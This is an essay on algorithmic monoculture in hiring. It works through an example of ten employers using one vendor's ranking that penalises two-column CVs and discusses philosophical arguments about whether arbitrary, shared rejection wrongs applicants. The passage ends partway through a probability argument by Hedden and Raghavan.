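# Shared candidate rankings in hiring: whether an arbitrary bias harms applicants when no group is targeted

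## What a shared ranking is, and what makes its bias arbitrary

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations make the same kind of decision with the same algorithm, or with algorithms so similar that their results largely agree. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants one crop can lose all of it to one disease. In hiring, monoculture means that many employers in effect use a single, shared ranking of applicants. In a polyculture, by contrast, each employer ranks applicants by its own method and makes mistakes that are at least partly its own. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have argued since 2022 that shared screening excludes people in a way that needs to be justified. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that most objections of this kind fail. Part of the disagreement concerns rankings that disfavour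 no race, sex or age group but still lead to the same people being rejected everywhere.

### Ten employers and one list

Suppose ten employers in one city are hiring bookkeepers, and the same 1,000 people apply to all ten. Each employer has time to read 400 applications carefully. At first, each uses its own rough idea of a good hire. One manager prefers long service at a single firm, another wants a spreadsheet certificate, and a third dislikes two-column CVs and rejects them unread. An applicant with a two-column CV has no chance with that third employer but still has a chance with the other nine.

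Now the ten employers buy the same vendor's software, and each reads the top 400 applications on the list it produces. The vendor built the software from the records of employed bookkeepers, few of whom happened to use a two-column layout. The software therefore ranks applicants who use that layout lower, although it has no bearing on how well anyone keeps books. Two hundred of the 1,000 applicants use two columns, and the penalty puts all of them below 400th place. About 80 of them would make the top 400 if the software ignored layout. Other applicants take those places, so each employer reads as many applications as before.

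Since all ten employers use the same ranking and the same cutoff, they all reject the same 600 people. Researchers call it systemic rejection when an applicant is rejected by every employer he or she applied to. They usually compare its rate with the independence baseline, which is the rate to expect if the employers' decisions were statistically independent. Here each employer rejects 60% of applicants, so the baseline is 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.6%, or six of the 1,000 applicants. Real managers' decisions would not be fully independent, because a weak bookkeeper tends to look weak to most of them, so the true figure for ten separate judgements would fall somewhere between six and 600.

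Suppose, finally, that two-column CVs are equally common among women and men, old and young, and every racial group. Then nobody has targeted a protected group, and an employer who checks its own results by race, sex and age will find nothing wrong, but the same 200 people still lose each time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a similar common worry, that applicants may be locked out of the market because the one algorithm everybody uses scores them low "for some reason".

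Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. The best-known is that of Kyle Behm, which Cathy O'Neil described in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Hedden and Raghavan retell. One employer after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. These employers shared a ranking, but Behm's complaint could rest on ordinary discrimination because disability law covers many mental health conditions, and no such law covers the bookkeepers.

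### Three things people call bias

Lawyers and most researchers on algorithmic fairness use "bias" to mean a disadvantage to a protected group, as when Black applicants get through less often than white ones. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, such as a score that is consistently too high or too low for a certain kind of person. People also use the word loosely for any fixed order of preference, so an employer who always puts experience above exam results is biased towards experience. Every ranking is biased in this loose sense because it has to put something first, so this kind of bias alone cannot be an objection to any ranking.

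The two-column penalty is a systematic error that underrates the same 200 people as bookkeepers at every employer. It disadvantages no group as long as the layout is equally common in all of them. It is also an arbitrary criterion, meaning that it does not serve the employer's own aims. Whether rejecting someone on such a basis wrongs them is a separate, moral question. A criterion can be arbitrary for one employer and not another. A studio that wants graphic designers may have good reason to care how a CV looks, but the same criterion is arbitrary when the software ranks bookkeepers.

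A score can be wrong about merit only if there is a truth about merit, and where employers cannot say what a good hire is, it is hard to tell an error from a mere preference. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) concede in *Picking on the Same Person* that merit in hiring is far more subjective than, for example, whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. They also say that some people can justifiably be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

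A trait can also look neutral and still correlate with group membership. Sarah Bana, an economist who has studied hiring software, gives an example in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*. One vendor has applicants pop balloons in a computer game to measure their appetite for risk, and risk looks very different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. Such a measure can act as a proxy, a stand-in for a characteristic that the software never receives as an input. So a group can lose out even if the vendor targets nobody. The bookkeepers' case stipulates that no group does, but in deployed systems somebody has to check.

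### Why employers disagree in the first place

Two managers who read the same CV may reach opposite verdicts for one of two reasons. They may want the same quality but judge it imperfectly, perhaps because one was tired or the CV was a poor guide. This kind of disagreement is evaluation noise. Or they may need different people. A firm with a chaotic back office wants a bookkeeper who can build a system from nothing, while a firm with a working system wants one who will leave it alone.

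The first formal models included only noise. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each candidate has one true value, which is the same for every employer and which nobody can observe directly. An employer who judges privately gets a randomly scrambled version of the true order. An accuracy parameter controls the amount of scrambling, and as accuracy rises without limit, the scrambled order converges on the true one. Two employers who judge privately get independent scrambles, while two who buy from the vendor get the same one. Hedden and Raghavan use models of the same family and acknowledge that a single objective ranking of candidates is an idealisation. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give more weight to companies' differing needs, which they say will likely make the best candidates differ from one company to the next.

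It helps to split an employer's score for an applicant into parts:

score = general ability + fit with this employer + error

When employers rank applicants separately, both the fit and the error vary by employer. A single shared list removes the fit term and replaces ten errors with one, and these are different losses. If the ten managers disagreed only because of noise, an applicant who moves on to the next employer gets a fresh estimate of the same ability, and a good bookkeeper who was unlucky once will probably not be unlucky ten times. If they disagreed because their needs differ, one employer's rejection was never strong evidence about the applicant's prospects elsewhere, and a shared list would send people to the wrong jobs even if it measured general ability perfectly.

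The split also shows how a chance error can become a consistent bias without anyone being prejudiced. If the vendor's training records had happened to include a few more two-column CVs, the penalty might never have arisen. Although the error came from a random difference in the records, the applicant faces it at all ten employers because they use the same ranking.

Employers can reject the same applicants without sharing software. Bommasani and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that managers at different firms will make the same choices if their firms have identical needs, and will also make the same mistakes if they share social prejudices. A run of rejections therefore does not prove that the employers used a shared algorithm.

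### From application to offer

At a large employer, a person usually applies, software scores the application, a recruiter looks at those that scored well enough, and the employer interviews some of these applicants and makes offers. The scoring step matters most here because few humans see the applications that score too low. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scoring system, from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the vendor's own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 became "do not recommend". The average position drew some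 2,400 applications, too many for employers to read them all, and applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to get any further.

An applicant is screened out when they fail at the scoring step, usually before any human has read the application. This differs from ending up without a job, because the applicant may pass somewhere else, and most applicants who pass do not get an offer. Creel focuses on whether a human ever considers the applicant. Hedden and Raghavan think that being screened in is often worth little to someone who is not hired, and they focus on who ends up with a job.

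Employers can come to share a ranking in several ways, most plainly by using the same vendor. According to the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, the users of HireVue, one of the largest vendors, included more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies in May 2023. But vendors often fit a separate model to each client, so employers with the same vendor don't necessarily share a ranking. At pymetrics, some models served several companies. Other clients had separate models, but 12 of the assessment games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for any further application within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect them all.

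Shared training data is a less visible route. Two vendors who learn from the same records of past hires can pick up the same accidental patterns without any contact between them. The same may happen when both build on one base model (also called a foundation model), a large general-purpose system that developers adapt to particular tasks. If the base model handles two-column pages badly, rival vendors' products may have the same fault. In a 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues call the general idea the component-sharing hypothesis and set out to test it. They hypothesize that the more parts deployed systems have in common, the more often those systems will fail the same people.

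In Smith's interview, Creel distinguishes a strict form of monoculture, in which one algorithm dominates a whole sector, from a weak form, which she considers more typical. In the weak form, developers build separate algorithms in similar ways from similar data, so their decisions are similar. Bana's definition is wider and includes very simple rules. If every employer in town requires a college degree, that requirement is also an algorithm, and it excludes the same people everywhere, though here applicants can see the rule and know what they lack.

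### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The standard American check on a selection procedure compares groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below "four-fifths (4/5) (or eighty percent)" as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Bommasani and colleagues (2026) also require the gap to be statistically significant, and they apply the test to each position separately because US guidelines define discrimination job by job.

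Suppose 500 of the bookkeepers who applied are women and 500 are men, and 100 in each group have two-column CVs. The top 400 all come from the other 400 women and 400 men, and half of each group get through. So 200 women and 200 men are selected, a rate of 40% for both, and the impact ratio is exactly 1.

Suppose instead that 150 women and only 50 men use two columns, perhaps because a careers service for women hands out a two-column template. Half of the other 350 women pass, or 175 of all 500 (35%). Half of the other 450 men pass, or 225 of all 500 (45%). The ratio of the two rates is about 0.78, which is below the rule's cutoff. The gap is also too large to attribute to chance. The usual test statistic, the difference between the two rates divided by its standard error, is 3.2, against a threshold of 1.96. With 20 women and 20 men and the same two rates, it would be about 0.6, and the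 employer would pass. The software is identical in both versions, and 200 people are rejected everywhere because of their page layout, but only the second version triggers the rule.

The rule's legal status is changing. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, violate the Constitution. In December the commission approved a final rule rescinding the selection guidelines, the human-resources association SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact after the June opinion. Researchers still commonly use the ratio as a measure.

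### What the case leaves open

The story doesn't settle whether the 200 bookkeepers have a complaint, or against whom. That depends partly on whether an employer owes applicants a relevant reason for rejecting them and, if so, whether the tenth rejection on the same bad ground is worse than the first. It also depends on whether a shared list changes how many people go without work or only which people do. Which of these happens could depend on how much employers' needs differ, and so could the size of the gaps between groups. Nobody can tell an arbitrary criterion from a useful one without some idea of what a good hire is and some record of how hires turn out. It is also unclear how often systems in use reject the same people more than chance would predict, and whether any existing fairness test would detect it.

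## Whether an arbitrary rejection wrongs the applicant

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision does not wrong the person who loses by it, unless some other right of that person's is at stake. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. Most people would call this manager foolish, and many would also call him unfair to the other applicants, but Creel and Hellman think the charge of unfairness is mistaken. They reach this conclusion by considering the different things people might mean by "arbitrary" and asking whether each one describes a wrong.

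### What the complaint could mean

An applicant who calls a rejection arbitrary might mean that it was unpredictable. People plan their lives around work, so they have an interest in knowing what employers look for. Creel and Hellman doubt that this interest amounts to a general right. If a firm advertises a list of qualifications and someone spends a weekend applying because of it, the firm may owe that person a decision based on those qualifications. The obligation would come from an implied promise or from the applicant's reliance on the advertisement, so an employer who advertised no qualifications would not have it. Creel and Hellman are unsure how far reliance binds an employer who did advertise them. An employer might interview three candidates who all fit the advertisement, realise from talking to them that she had misunderstood the job, and hire someone with quite different qualities.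 She does not appear to have wronged any of the three.

The applicant might also mean by "arbitrary" that no rule constrained the decision. This hardly fits an algorithm, which by definition follows rules and returns the same result for the same inputs. A related complaint is that nobody can understand the rule. The two authors describe an employer who announces that he will hire whomever he wants, and whose choices follow a pattern that neither he nor the applicants can see. The authors don't think it is clear that he wrongs the people he turns down. American law does require lenders to explain why they refused a loan, which may look like a right to a sensible reason. But explanations serve other purposes. They make it harder to hide a decision based on race or sex, tell people what to improve, and let a borrower correct a false record of bankruptcy. Applicants could understand a rule about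 shoelaces, and even buy a pair to satisfy it, but the rule would still be silly.

The most natural meaning of "arbitrary" is unreasonable, which raises the question of whose reasons count. A bank might refuse a loan for the public's sake, because too many such loans would bring down the housing market. It might refuse for the borrower's sake, because a default would ruin her credit, or simply because it does not expect to make money. Requiring a reason that serves the public or the borrower assumes that the bank has a duty to them. Such duties may exist, but a bank that ignored them would do wrong by neglecting the public or the borrower, and calling its decision arbitrary would add nothing to that criticism. So Creel and Hellman judge arbitrariness by the employer's or lender's own aims, as in the bookkeepers' case, and think that this sense of the word fits the ordinary complaint best.

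An applicant rejected by lottery might object that a firm should at least have a reason for denying him something important. One reply is that an employer can have a reason for drawing lots, such as the belief that this is the fairest way to hand out jobs. The applicant may disagree, and the lottery may do nothing for the firm, but then his objection is again that the firm chose a method that does not serve its own aims.

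### Is there a duty to choose well?

A complaint that a rejection was arbitrary has to be about how the selection method performs across all the cases it decides. Suppose a test sorts 90 of every 100 applicants correctly, and a good bookkeeper is among the ten it gets wrong. Her rejection was a mistake, but it was not arbitrary in the sense just given. Every test makes mistakes, and the employer has reason to keep using this one unless a better one is available.

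Anyone who makes this complaint also has to specify whether the employer's duty depends on the facts or on the evidence, because she may have good evidence for a test that in fact picks badly. A fact-relative duty would require her to use whatever actually works, even against her own evidence, which is an odd thing to require of anyone. An evidence-relative duty would require her to avoid methods that the evidence counts against. This is more plausible, and Creel and Hellman take it to be the best version of the complaint.

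They then point out that this complaint is peculiar, because the applicant is telling the employer that she owes it to other people "to do what seems reasonably likely to be good for you". They agree that employers should weigh applicants' interests against their own, but it doesn't follow that an employer must look after her own interests competently. The manager with the shoelace rule runs his firm badly, but they find no general duty to applicants to run it better.

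Although the two-column penalty is an arbitrary criterion, an employer who bought the software on good evidence that it beat any other method she could use did not act arbitrarily by this standard, even towards the bookkeepers whom the penalty pushed out of the top 400. She would be acting arbitrarily if she learned of the penalty, could remove it, and left it in place.

The exceptions all depend on something besides arbitrariness. An employer who promised to use certain criteria may wrong applicants by using others. Someone who took a degree because employers in a field demanded it may have a claim based on reliance, and this looks stronger than the claim of the three interviewees, since a degree takes years and an application takes a few evenings. In criminal justice, people have other rights that entitle them to non-arbitrary decisions. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant because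 of her race or sex also wrongs her, even though race and sex sometimes correlate with qualities he wants and using them as proxies can serve his aims. A demand for rational grounds may help to expose such decisions, as American courts hope when they use "rationality review" to "smoke out" illegitimate government purposes. Creel and Hellman take no position on whether it would work on algorithms.

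### Treating like cases alike

A rejected applicant may care less about the employer's efficiency than about the person who got through. He may say that he was just as good and that an employer should treat like cases alike. If he means only that the employer should apply one rule to everybody, software does this more reliably than most managers, and even the shoelace rule meets that standard. Consistency can also spread an error, because a rule that wrongly rejects one good applicant must then reject everyone like her.

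So he must be objecting to the content of the rule. Creel and Hellman borrow the legal scholar Peter Westen's argument that people are alike or unalike only relative to some purpose. Jane is short, Joe is tall, and they make widgets equally well. A firm hiring widget makers should treat them as alike, but the coach of a men's basketball team should not. If the firm's software picks Jane and passes over Joe, the firm has failed to treat like cases alike. But this only means that it has missed a good widget maker it would have wanted, so Joe is again complaining that the firm is inefficient.

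Westen went further in 1982 and called the principle empty. He argued that deciding who is alike requires outside values, and that anyone who has those values doesn't need the principle. Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that this proves only that equality is not enough by itself. He thought people still need the concept because no other concept implies that treating people differently matters at all. Christopher Peters agreed that the traditional formula is a tautology but identified a version that is not, in which an employer's treatment of one person is itself a reason to treat another the same way. This version would give Joe a complaint unrelated to efficiency, but a weak one, because the firm could answer it by rejecting Jane as well.

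### The claim of the best qualified

Many people want employers not only to be consistent but to hire the best applicant, an idea long expressed by the slogan "careers open to talents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders views of this kind from least to most demanding. The least demanding form of formal equality of opportunity requires only that no law or coercion keep anyone out of the competition. More demanding forms also require employers to publicise vacancies and forbid nepotism and discrimination by race, sex or religion. The meritocratic conception also requires employers to choose the best-qualified applicant. A manager with a shoelace rule could meet all of these requirements except the last.

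There is also a good argument for accepting that requirement. A natural reason why an employer should not reject someone for her race is that race has nothing to do with the work. Shoelaces have nothing to do with the work either, so if irrelevance is what makes the racist employer's decision wrong, the shoelace rule is wrong in the same way, even though it does less damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andrew Mason makes the related point that it is hard to say which discrimination is unfair without some account of what counts as a legitimate qualification. Janet Radcliffe Richards disagrees, and holds that a ban on discrimination and a rule of merit are not necessarily connected.

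Someone who believes in hiring on merit does not have to claim that employers have a duty to be efficient, and so can accept most of what Creel and Hellman argue. The encyclopedia entry describes an unprejudiced restaurant owner in a racist neighbourhood who would lose customers by hiring a waiter from a minority. Rejecting the waiter serves the owner's aims but still seems wrong, so merit has to mean something other than usefulness to the employer. This makes the view hard to pin down, because employers write the job descriptions, and the principle that the best qualified should get the job does not determine what makes someone qualified.

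George Sher argues that the best applicant has a claim to the job because employers should respect people as agents. People train for years and give up other things to become good at something, and an employer who chooses by merit responds to what they have made of themselves. An employer with a shoelace rule ignores that work. David Miller appeals instead to desert, arguing that workers deserve pay that matches the value they produce and that hiring by merit makes a match more likely.

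Carey, in *Justice in Hiring* (2024), rejects both arguments. He says an employer can respect candidates' agency by recognising that they have made themselves good enough for the job. Agency also concerns what people go on to do, and the job may do more for the future of someone other than the best candidate. In reply to Miller, he says a firm can keep pay in line with value by hiring a less qualified person on a lower salary and tying later rises to performance. He doesn't think effort can support the claim either, since the best candidate may hardly have tried and the worst may have worked extremely hard. Applicants form expectations about how firms will choose, but a firm can meet these by announcing its rules in advance, even if one of them is a shoelace rule.

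Even a theory that values qualifications may give the best candidate for a job no claim to it. Norman Daniels argued in 1978 for assigning people to jobs in whatever way makes the whole workforce most productive. In his example, Jill does each of two jobs better than Jack, and both prefer the first. Suppose Jill would produce 10 units in the first job and 9 in the second, while Jack would produce 8 and 3. Together they would produce 13 units if Jill got the first job and 17 if Jack did. Daniels would give the first job to Jack, although Jill is better at it.

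Employers might also have a duty to hire on merit that they don't owe to applicants. The paper *The Duty to Hire on Merit* separates arguments that give the best candidate a claim to the job from arguments about everyone else with a stake in the choice, including colleagues, clients and shareholders. A hospital that knowingly hires an incompetent surgeon does something seriously wrong, but its patients have the strongest complaint.

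The sceptics would leave employers a good deal of freedom. Matt Cavanagh argued in *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002) that merit has more to do with efficiency than with fairness and that nobody should impose it on employers. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the view with a business owner who puts family first and hires a nephew over a better candidate. The reviewer objects that this freedom suits private firms much better than public bodies, where an official has no right to favour a brother-in-law. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, discusses a small-business owner who hires the first minimally qualified person to walk in. If this owner does nothing wrong, a better candidate who would have come the next day had no right to the job. But Waldron thinks Cavanagh overlooked that people reasonably value an economy in which their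 efforts make some difference, and deplore arrangements that systematically ignore some people's efforts while guaranteeing others success.

### Back to the shoelaces

The owner who hires the first adequate applicant is a problem for the view that the best candidate has a right to the job, but less of a problem for the view that employers only have to avoid rejecting people for irrelevant reasons. He rejects nobody he has considered and found adequate. Several critics of merit hold something close to the second view. Shlomi Segall (2012), in *Should the Best Qualified Be Appointed?*, calls the claim of the best qualified groundless but keeps a ban on discrimination. That ban covers morally arbitrary grounds such as race, according to a review of his book *Equality and Opportunity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

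Carey goes furthest in this direction. Work gives people pay, skills, company and recognition, and most have no easier way to get them. Since there are not enough jobs for everyone who wants one, he argues, employers need very good reasons for preferring one candidate to another. They may turn away people who could not do the job properly, but everyone who could has an equal claim to it, and a lottery is often the fairest way to choose. On this view, the shoelace manager wrongs every adequate applicant he excludes for wearing the wrong laces, and the best of them has no special grievance. The view also implies that an employer who always picks the top scorer usually wrongs the adequate runners-up, which many people will find hard to accept.

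A shoelace rule resembles a lottery if nobody knows about it and people choose their laces for no particular reason, because luck then decides who gets the interview. But a lottery gives each entrant a new chance with every draw, while an applicant who always wears brown laces has no chance with this manager however often she applies. David Bishop, in a letter to the London Review of Books about Waldron's review, thought that such preferences do no harm to equal opportunity. He imagines an employer who picks Ernest over the far better qualified Jack because he loves the name Ernest. Jack, he says, was just as likely to meet an employer who preferred the name Jack. That argument depends on employers having different preferences.

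Creel and Hellman could resist part of this. The shoelace manager has a fixed number of interviews to give, so if he dropped his rule, one applicant would gain a place and another, whose interests may be equally strong, would lose one. Creel and Hellman accept that an employer should take applicants' interests into account, but the fact that the manager could drop his rule without losing anything does not by itself show that he fails to weigh the interests of the people he excludes. To show that he wrongs the applicant in brown laces, one has to show that she had a better claim than the applicant in purple, or at least a claim to the same chance. Their argument refutes the idea that she can demand efficiency, but it does not address Carey's equal claim, which is not among the meanings they consider. How strong that claim is depends on what a private employer owes to strangers who apply, and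 the merit theorists, the sceptics and Carey all start from different answers.

### If the wrong is disrespect

Theories of discrimination suggest another way the manager might wrong people, regardless of who was best. Sangiuliano's Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Discrimination*, starts from a generic definition, on which to discriminate against people is to disadvantage them because of some trait they have. Some philosophers allow any trait to count, so that a restaurant owner who refuses to serve Scorpios discriminates against them. Others require the trait to be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people deal with one another across many parts of life, as race, sex and religion do but star signs and shoelaces do not.

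Whether a decision is arbitrary is a poor guide to whether it is discriminatory. An employer who tosses a coin to choose between two applicants decides arbitrarily, but few would say that he discriminates against the loser. A restaurant owner who rejects applicants of a particular race because his customers are racist does discriminate, even though he has a good business reason.

Some theories hold that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Larry Alexander originally traced the disrespect to a false belief that the victim has less moral worth, and Cavanagh traced it to undeserved contempt for the victim. If the shoelace manager merely likes purple, he is not disrespectful on either account, because he neither thinks people in brown laces matter less nor holds them in contempt.

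Benjamin Eidelson's (2015) more demanding account looks at how a person deliberates. As Sangiuliano explains it, respecting people as equals means trying to find out what their interests are, treating those interests as reasons, and giving them the same weight as anyone else's unless something justifies a difference. On this account, disrespect need not involve a trait with a social meaning. A manager would disrespect applicants if he cared less about what happened to them because they wore brown laces, but not if he gave everybody's interests their due and then used laces to choose among equally good applicants. Perhaps the most likely manager is one who gives no thought to any applicant's interests. But he also fails the applicants in purple laces, including the one he hires, so it is hard to see his failure as a wrong done to the rejected in particular.

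Harm-based theories of discrimination seem to depend less on social meaning, since losing a job over shoelaces can harm a person as much as losing it to prejudice. However, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson emphasise the harm that many discriminatory acts together do to people who are already badly off, and one manager's preference about shoelaces adds nothing to that harm. Sangiuliano notes that some philosophers still find isolated, idiosyncratic discrimination objectionable.

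The two-column penalty does not involve even an odd preference like the manager's. Nobody at the vendor or the firms thought about page layout, let alone felt contempt for applicants who use two columns. On Eidelson's account, the fault, if any, would be that people took too little care. An employer who never asks what her software penalises, when the livelihoods of a thousand applicants may depend on it, has arguably not made the effort that respect requires. The applicants could object to this even if every criterion in the software turned out to be relevant.

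## Whether the same rejection everywhere is a different kind of wrong

An applicant whom one manager rejects for wearing brown shoelaces can apply to the firm across the street. If every firm in town adopts the same rule, she has nowhere else to apply. Creel and Hellman see no wrong in the single manager's rule, but they think the case changes when the rule spreads and the applicant loses a large part of the opportunities in an important area of life. They call this systemic exclusion, and they hold that it needs a justification and that an arbitrary ranking has none.

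### A harm that needs a justification

The argument is that losing access to most jobs or most loans seriously damages a person's life, and that serious damage needs a justification. An employer's obvious justification for using a ranking is that it finds good workers. An arbitrary ranking doesn't do that, so the employer has no justification for using it. Creel and Hellman doubt that even a rational ranking, which does find good workers, is always justified. It is rational only in the sense that it serves the firm's own aims, and those aims may not outweigh the harm to a person who can't find work anywhere.

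Arbitrariness matters only indirectly, much as it does in disparate-impact law. An employer whose test disadvantages a racial group can sometimes defend the test as a business necessity, but not if it is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman argue that a similar justification is owed to people who may have nothing in common except a low score. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his co-authors had rejected requiring fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier could then count as unfair to the people it misjudges. Creel and Hellman agree that misjudging those people once is not unfair, but they object to misjudging the same people repeatedly.

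The argument depends mostly on the claim that broad exclusion is a harm of this kind. Creel and Hellman say they don't argue for this claim because doing so would take an article or a book, but they expect many moral theories to support it. For example, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum ask whether people can develop an adequate range of capacities, and Joseph Raz asks whether they have enough opportunity for real freedom. John Rawls focuses on how the least well-off fare, and Elizabeth Anderson on whether society sorts people into a hierarchy of esteem or domination.

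These theories do not all apply to the same cases, however. Rawls's concern covers the 200 bookkeepers with two-column CVs only if they end up among the worst off, and many of them may find other work. Raz's covers them if the work still open to them leaves too narrow a choice. Anderson's fits least well, because people who happen to share a page layout hardly form a caste, unless long unemployment itself lowers their standing. Creel and Hellman allow for some of this by treating exclusion as a matter of degree, worse when more employers use the ranking and worse in employment than in less important parts of life. They say software that captured the whole hiring market would establish a "monopoly of opportunity".

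Bommasani and colleagues (2026) draw on research about unemployment to explain the harm. Long unemployment can use up savings and damage physical and mental health, and repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work. They add that someone who applies to two employers might reasonably expect two separate evaluations, and so two chances, but if both employers use the same model, she gets the same score twice. Employers could correct that expectation by telling applicants which software they share, but this would do nothing about the unemployment.

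### Bottlenecks

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin explains more fully why narrow routes to opportunity matter. In *Bottlenecks* (2014), he discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society in which warriors have all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Suppose this society sends every child to the same warrior academy from birth, so nobody has a head start. A child with a gift for music still has a complaint, because the only route to a good life requires a talent she lacks. Another child might make a good warrior but fail the contest because it measures the wrong things.

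Fishkin calls such narrow places bottlenecks and classifies them by severity and legitimacy. Severity combines pervasiveness and strictness. Pervasiveness is the range of people and opportunities a bottleneck affects, and strictness runs from a weak preference to an absolute requirement. Legitimacy depends on how good the justification for the bottleneck is. The bar exam is a strict bottleneck with a good justification. The shoelace rule at a single firm is arbitrary but mild, because it affects few opportunities. The two-column penalty is arbitrary and strict, because no bookkeeper who uses the layout gets past it. Its pervasiveness depends on how much of the available work the ten employers control.

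Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) apply this scheme to software in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. Like Fishkin, they give severity priority. They think a severe but legitimate bottleneck deserves more scrutiny than a mild but illegitimate one. This is close to Creel and Hellman's view that even a rational ranking may lack sufficient justification. Jain and colleagues want no algorithm or group of algorithms to form a severe bottleneck, a goal they call algorithmic pluralism.

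Jain and colleagues then ask what has to be plural. It could be the components of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision processes, the decision-makers, or the kinds of people who get opportunities they value. To separate these, they imagine a rich society where a single decision-maker uses one algorithm and one criterion, which gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% every year. Many different people in this society still have repeated chances to do well. They conclude that only pluralism in the kinds of people who get opportunities is necessary, and that the other kinds are valuable insofar as they bring it about. On this view, ten vendors who all chose the same applicants would add nothing of value, and employers may share a ranking as long as the same people don't keep losing.

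The imagined society has places for nearly everyone. In a labour market with fewer jobs than applicants, opening more routes to a job may change who gets one without adding any jobs. The main reply to Creel starts from this point.

### What the excluded could reasonably reject

In the abstract for the *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, Creel asks whether it is unfair to let a system's quirks consistently exclude a small number of people, and if so, whether the unfairness depends on a correlation with bias. Hedden and Raghavan describe an unpublished manuscript in which she answers by arguing that the harm of a shared ranking does not reduce to discrimination.

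The manuscript relies on contractualism, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. Roughly, an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. The test is to compare the objection of the person who fares worst under the arrangement with other people's objections to the alternatives. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel claims that the systemically excluded could reasonably reject shared ranking as an overall system, provided that a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce the exclusion and not merely move it to other people.

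Both conditions matter. If the alternative ruined the firms, their owners and employees might have objections as strong as those of the excluded applicants. And if the vendor penalized some other layout instead of the two-column one, a different set of bookkeepers would be in the same position, so the change would not resolve the objection.

Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. Creel and Hellman had already given an example. Out of 1,000 applicants for a job, ten are well qualified, including Alice and Juan. One model finds nine of them and misses Juan, while an equally accurate model finds nine and misses Alice. If every firm uses the first model, none of them will short-list Juan. If the software instead chooses between the two models at random for each decision, both Alice and Juan will make some short-lists. A firm loses nothing by this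 when the models are equally accurate, although experiments are needed to find out what it would lose in practice. All the firms could still use the same software, because its results would vary.

### Counting jobs

Creel measures exclusion at the screening stage. A candidate has a chance, in her sense, if she receives "an algorithmic score that guarantees that the candidate will receive human consideration". Hedden and Raghavan think this is the wrong stage at which to measure it. They say it would be absurd to tell a team that missed the playoffs that it had no chance of the championship when the season began. An applicant who fails the screening likewise had a chance earlier, such as while preparing her application.

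They concede that passing the screening can be worth something by itself. It may give an applicant confidence or interview practice, and human attention might even be good in its own right, though Creel is officially neutral on this. But someone who doesn't get an interview, and never learns that a recruiter read her CV, has gained little. They therefore ask who ends up with a job. They also assume that firms hire purely by algorithm, reasoning that if this extreme form of sharing is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

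The simplest version of the exclusion objection is that, with a shared ranking, rejection by one firm means rejection by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this overlooks the other candidates. If firms hire in turn, the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. More generally, if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share a ranking. If each of the ten employers hires five bookkeepers, 50 of the 1,000 applicants get jobs and 950 don't, however the firms rank them.

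The impression that separate rankings would reduce unemployment may come from imagining that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. More people would then clear at least one of ten separate thresholds than would clear a single shared one, but only because the firms would be filling more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect separate rankings to reduce unemployment substantially without evidence that they would. They mention one small exception, which is that firms all pursuing the same few candidates may fail to fill some posts.

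With separate rankings, a person can go jobless even if no algorithm puts her at the bottom. If each firm hires one person and each has a different favourite, she can come second everywhere and still not be hired. This is a problem for the argument that a shared ranking makes joblessness more likely because only one algorithm, rather than every algorithm, has to put her at the bottom.

Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 hires first. If the firms share a ranking, C gets no job when she is ranked third, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, or one third.

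If the firms rank separately, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Two of Firm 1's six rankings put A first. Firm 1 then hires A, and Firm 2 chooses between B and C. Three of Firm 2's six rankings place B above C, so C loses in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In the same way, she loses in another six pairs when Firm 1 hires B. When Firm 1 ranks C first, it hires her. She is therefore jobless in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one third.

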